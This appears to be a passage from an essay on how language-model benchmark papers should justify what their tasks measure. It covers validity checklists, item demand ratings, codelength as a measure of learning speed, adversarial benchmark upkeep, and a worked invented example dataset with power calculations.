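Error analysis can directly check a test's validity. If models fail a reasoning test because they reason badly, the test is probably working, but if they fail because they misread the instructions, it needs revision. The GSM8K paper attributes the difficulty of its word problems to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend finding out how much of each a problem requires. They would also let models answer with an arithmetic expression for a program to evaluate, so that calculation errors don't count as bad reasoning. They don't expect every benchmark to meet every point on their checklist,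 and suggest publishing it as an appendix with a reason for each omission.

*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from educational testing called evidence-centered design. Benchmark designers first state which systems the benchmark is for, who will use the results and how to interpret them. They then make five decisions: which capabilities to measure, which items could provide evidence about them, how to instruct or train the model, which items to put in the test, and how to turn answers into scores. For each decision, they describe their choice, justify it and support the justification with evidence. They work through the process using a worksheet of 20 questions.

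Liu and colleagues filled in the worksheet for SuperGLUE, HELM and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The SuperGLUE paper mentions "causal reasoning" without defining it or explaining how it contributes to general language understanding. HELM reuses BoolQ's questions to measure social bias, among other things, but BoolQ's creators didn't write them for that purpose, and the team found no argument that they are suitable for it. Authors often defended a scoring rule only by noting that it was standard. The worksheet is good at exposing missing arguments, but the team tried it only on finished benchmarks, so it is unknown whether authors who start with it produce better benchmarks.

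Authors could complete both forms without relating the capability to general language competence, so neither form fully meets Schlangen's request. The last point on the checklist comes closest, since it requires a comparison with similar benchmarks. To establish discriminant validity, authors would also need to compare their benchmark with benchmarks of other capabilities.

### Rating what each item demands

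Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate every test item on the same 18 scales, which run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as understanding text, reasoning logically and working out what other people think. Five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty: how unusual an item is and how long it takes. They separately score how hard it is to guess the answer.

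In a well-known psychological test, for example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. To predict where Sally will look, a reader must track her false belief. This item might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") is a collection of 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which GPT-4o rated using written descriptions and three examples for each level. On a sample, GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people; the average agreement was 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

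A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, the researchers use only items on which no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, and its average accuracy on the roughly 3,800 items used for this estimate was 62 percent. Repeating the 699 hardest items 500 times would lower the average to below 40 percent, but the ability would still be 4.3. Unlike the factors from factor analysis, the estimate also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested.

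Comparing a model's abilities with an item's demands can explain why the model fails. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it falls short on the second scale, however strong it is on the third.

To make more exact predictions, the team trained a small program for each of 15 models. The program takes an item's ratings, including the one for guessing, and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. The researchers scored these predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that the program gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They compared the program with a language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of the questions:

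| Items to predict | Program using the ratings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

On new benchmarks, the program's probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. The ratings are therefore most useful on material unlike anything the researchers have tested before, which is where a paper introducing a new task needs them.

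The predictions work less well for stronger models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute such declines partly to a shortage of very difficult items, which must be a greater problem for the models of late 2026.

Good predictions also don't prove that the 18 scales correspond to separate abilities. Six of the scales predicted success about as well as the full set, so much of the accuracy may come from knowing roughly how hard an item is. The collection also contains few items that demand much expression or social understanding, and only about 300 for estimating how well models reason about other minds, so it is least informative about abilities that are especially important in conversation.

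Other researchers have reused the method in *Scales++* (2025), which applies 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test items that cost less to run. The ratings would be easy to add to a new-task paper, but they describe only what an item appears to demand. In the invented dataset where every sentence about giraffes is true, a rater would see a test of vision, even though a model could label those sentences correctly without it. A model that often succeeds on items far above its estimated ability may have found a shortcut of this kind.

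### Measuring how quickly a system learns

Final scores don't measure how many training examples a system needed. Yogatama and colleagues compare a model that reaches 90 percent after a hundred examples with one that needs a million to reach 90 percent but eventually reaches 92. They consider the first model better at learning, although a leaderboard would rank it second.

They measure learning speed by codelength. Suppose Alice has a set of questions with answers and Bob has only the questions. Both have the same untrained copy of a model. Alice sends Bob the answers one at a time, and after each one, both train their copies on all the answers so far. The better the model predicts the next answer, the less information Alice has to send. The total, in bits, is

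ℓ = log₂ k − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here k is the number of possible answers, and log₂ k is the number of bits needed to send the first answer, before the model has learned anything. The sum runs from the second example to the last, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for example i after training on the earlier examples.

Take two invented models that learn a yes/no task from five examples:

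| Example | Fast learner: probability of correct answer | Bits | Slow learner: probability of correct answer | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Total | | 1.62 | | 3.13 |

Both models end with the same confidence in the correct answer, so they would score the same on a final test. But the slower-learning model has almost twice the codelength.

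Retraining after every example would take too much computation, so Yogatama and colleagues divided SQuAD's training data into eight blocks of about 10,000 examples and retrained after each block. They compared ordinary BERT with a version first trained on other language tasks. The extra training raised the final F1 score only from 86.5 to 87.1, but cut the codelength from 102,400 bits to 31,700.

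The researchers attribute much of this difference to the choice of earlier tasks. Many of those tasks also required the model to pick an answer out of a passage, so it already knew what to do and scored 62.9 before it saw any SQuAD examples. Codelength showed a large head start that the final score didn't show, but it can't separate how much of a head start comes from understanding language and how much from knowing the format.

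Codelength also depends on the order of the examples, and it ignores the model's size and the cost of training it. Measuring codelength would take much less computation if researchers added examples to the prompt instead of retraining the model, but they would still need the probabilities that the model assigns to answers. Since leading models can do most language tasks from a description alone, the measure would distinguish between them only on tasks with unfamiliar words or rules.

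In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020), Tal Linzen objected to the usual practice of pretraining a model on any amount of text, fine-tuning it, and testing it on examples from the same source as the fine-tuning data. A system can outscore others on such a test by learning from far more text than any person encounters and by fitting the quirks of the dataset. Linzen wanted evaluations that reward systems for generalizing as quickly and robustly as people do.

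Schlangen suggested that the real benchmark might eventually be the course of development, with tasks as "only measures, not targets". Children progress from simple interactions to complex ones, whereas researchers in 2020 would train a model on almost any task from the start. Researchers introducing a task could follow this suggestion by testing copies of a model saved at several points in pretraining, to see which abilities appear before the new one. Schlangen didn't explain how to score the order in which abilities appear. A model that learned in a different order from children could still end up just as competent, so the order is more useful for understanding models than for ranking them.

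### Keeping a benchmark in working order

In 2021, Samuel Bowman and George Dahl proposed four criteria for language understanding benchmarks. A benchmark should be valid, have reliable labels, include enough items to detect real differences between systems, and discourage building systems with harmful social biases. Authors can check these points before publication, but systems keep changing afterwards.

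Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) presented *Dynabench*, a platform that replaces a fixed test with successive rounds. People write examples that they hope a current model will get wrong, and other people check that the intended answers are correct. Researchers can use the new examples to test and train models, then put a stronger model into the next round. In the first four tasks, 33 to 44 percent of the examples were confirmed model errors. Models that scored above 90 percent on SNLI and MultiNLI got no more than half right on two rounds of language inference examples.

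An example meant to fool a model cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. The cost rises as models improve, because people need more attempts to fool them. In the later inference rounds, online workers fooled the model less than one time in ten. Kiela and colleagues argued that the method could still be a bargain if the benchmarks lasted longer.

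Scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable. The team points out that researchers already accept this for annual translation competitions and recommends also testing new systems on earlier rounds.

Bowman and Dahl had a more serious objection. If researchers select items because today's models fail them, those models will score poorly, but the low scores don't show which ability they lack. If the model that people are trying to fool is bad at negation, for example, the new items will contain a lot of negation, and a rival that handles negation well but handles time poorly will look much better overall than it is. Kiela and colleagues suggest using several different models at once, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also report that training question-answering systems only on items chosen to fool models made them worse on ordinary questions.

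Items written to be difficult for models can also give noisier results. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) examined small models that differed only in the random choices made during training. The models' results varied more on HellaSwag and two other benchmarks with deliberately difficult items than on the remaining benchmarks. Changing the items can keep a benchmark useful for longer, but authors still have to specify what the new items should test.

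Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, regularly added items and leaderboards that show uncertainty. They also want authors to decide at the outset when to revise or retire a benchmark, for example once the best systems are statistically indistinguishable. Such a rule takes almost no effort to write. It is easier to agree on before a benchmark becomes popular, because its owners and the top-ranked developers may later have reasons to keep the benchmark.

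### One invented paper, two justifications

Imagine a dataset called StillHere. Each item is a short story in which people move around a house, followed by a question such as "Who is in the kitchen at the end?" The usual justification might read:

> Following a story is central to human language understanding. StillHere is a challenging new dataset of 10,000 stories. A model must handle coreference, time, negation and commonsense reasoning to answer its questions. The best model scores 61 percent and people score 96, which leaves a lot of room for progress toward general language understanding.

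All of this might be true, and readers still wouldn't know what to conclude if a model scored 90 the following year. The gap between models and people shows that the task is hard for models, but not why. A better version would be:

> StillHere tests whether a model keeps its record of people's locations up to date as a story reports changes. Readers need such a record whenever a text or conversation describes a changing situation. They also need many abilities that StillHere doesn't test. We make three predictions. Among stories of equal length, models will make more mistakes on those with more moves. Models will give different answers when we change "Ana left" to "Ana almost left". Training a model on StillHere will improve its results on puzzles about shuffled objects, but not on MMLU's exam questions or WinoGrande's pronoun puzzles, which rarely require tracking. If training adds 20 points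 on new StillHere stories but less than 2 on the shuffled-object puzzles, we will conclude that the model has learned patterns specific to our stories.

The paper predicts the effects of training because newer models do better on almost everything, so simply comparing finished models wouldn't reveal much. It could also compare models with the same overall capability on a common scale.

The training experiment needs a control. A second copy of the model could train on the same stories with questions that require no tracking, such as what colour Ana's coat is. If both copies improve equally on shuffled objects, the cause is more likely to be practice at answering questions about short texts than better tracking. The experiment should also repeat each training run, since some apparent failures of transfer in earlier experiments came from unstable training.

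The other reforms would add the following:

| Addition | In the StillHere paper |
|---|---|
| Demand ratings | Ratings for every story, to check that it requires attention to detail but no specialist knowledge |
| Shortcut checks | Scores for models that see only the question or only the last two sentences |
| Learning speed | Scores with 0, 4, 16 and 64 examples in the prompt |
| Statistical power | Enough test stories to detect a difference of 3 points |
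| Upkeep | New stories every year, and retirement once the five best models are indistinguishable two years in a row |

The number of test stories follows from a standard formula. To detect a true difference d between two models four times out of five, at the usual 95 percent standard, the authors need about

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the models' typical accuracy. If p is 0.8 and d is 0.03, n is about 2,800. The formula treats the two models' results as independent. Because both models answer the same stories, a smaller number may be enough.

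2,800 test stories would cost around $2,800 at Dynabench's price of about a dollar per example. The shortcut checks only require running existing models, and the training experiment could use a small open model. These additions seem affordable for a group that can already pay for 10,000 stories.

### What if the theory is wrong?

Theories of human language may not describe how models work. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, support the use of psychological measurement in AI but warn against simply borrowing human concepts. For example, psychologists consider processing speed a sign of intelligence in people, but small language models usually run faster than large ones without being more intelligent. Psychologists also revise their concepts; they first treated self-esteem as a single trait and later divided it into several.

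A model might answer StillHere's questions without keeping any record as it reads, by searching the finished story for the last sentence that mentions each person. Its errors might then depend little on the number of moves, contrary to the first prediction. The paper would have been wrong about how the model works, but its own experiment would have revealed the mistake. The usual justification would have given no reason to check whether errors depend on the number of moves.

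Theory can also be slow to develop, and researchers built speech recognition systems and BERT without waiting for it. If conferences accepted only benchmarks based on established theory, they might have rejected both SNLI and GLUE. It would be more reasonable to ask for a falsifiable claim that other researchers can test later.

### Which papers should be exempt?

Strict requirements could discourage useful work, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework might do so because its documentation and experiments take time and money. They also worry that authors will treat it as a formality. A small group with an original dataset may be unable to train several models, but it can still publish its predictions. A dataset that is a poor test may also be valuable for training, as SNLI was in instruction tuning despite its shortcuts.

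Many datasets don't need a claim about general competence. Suppose researchers collect questions that Maltese speakers ask a health service, with answers checked by doctors. The dataset is worth having if it helps people get good answers in Maltese. The researchers should explain who will use it, which kinds of question it covers and how they checked the answers. If they call it a test of "medical reasoning", they need evidence for that too.

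A paper should also show that its task has practical value. Haupt and colleagues compared a widely used collection of benchmark questions, including MMLU and HellaSwag, with the preferences of 1,500 workers about using AI in their jobs. Few of the questions involved the work that these workers most wanted AI to improve. The Maltese dataset could avoid this problem by using real questions from the health service instead of invented ones.
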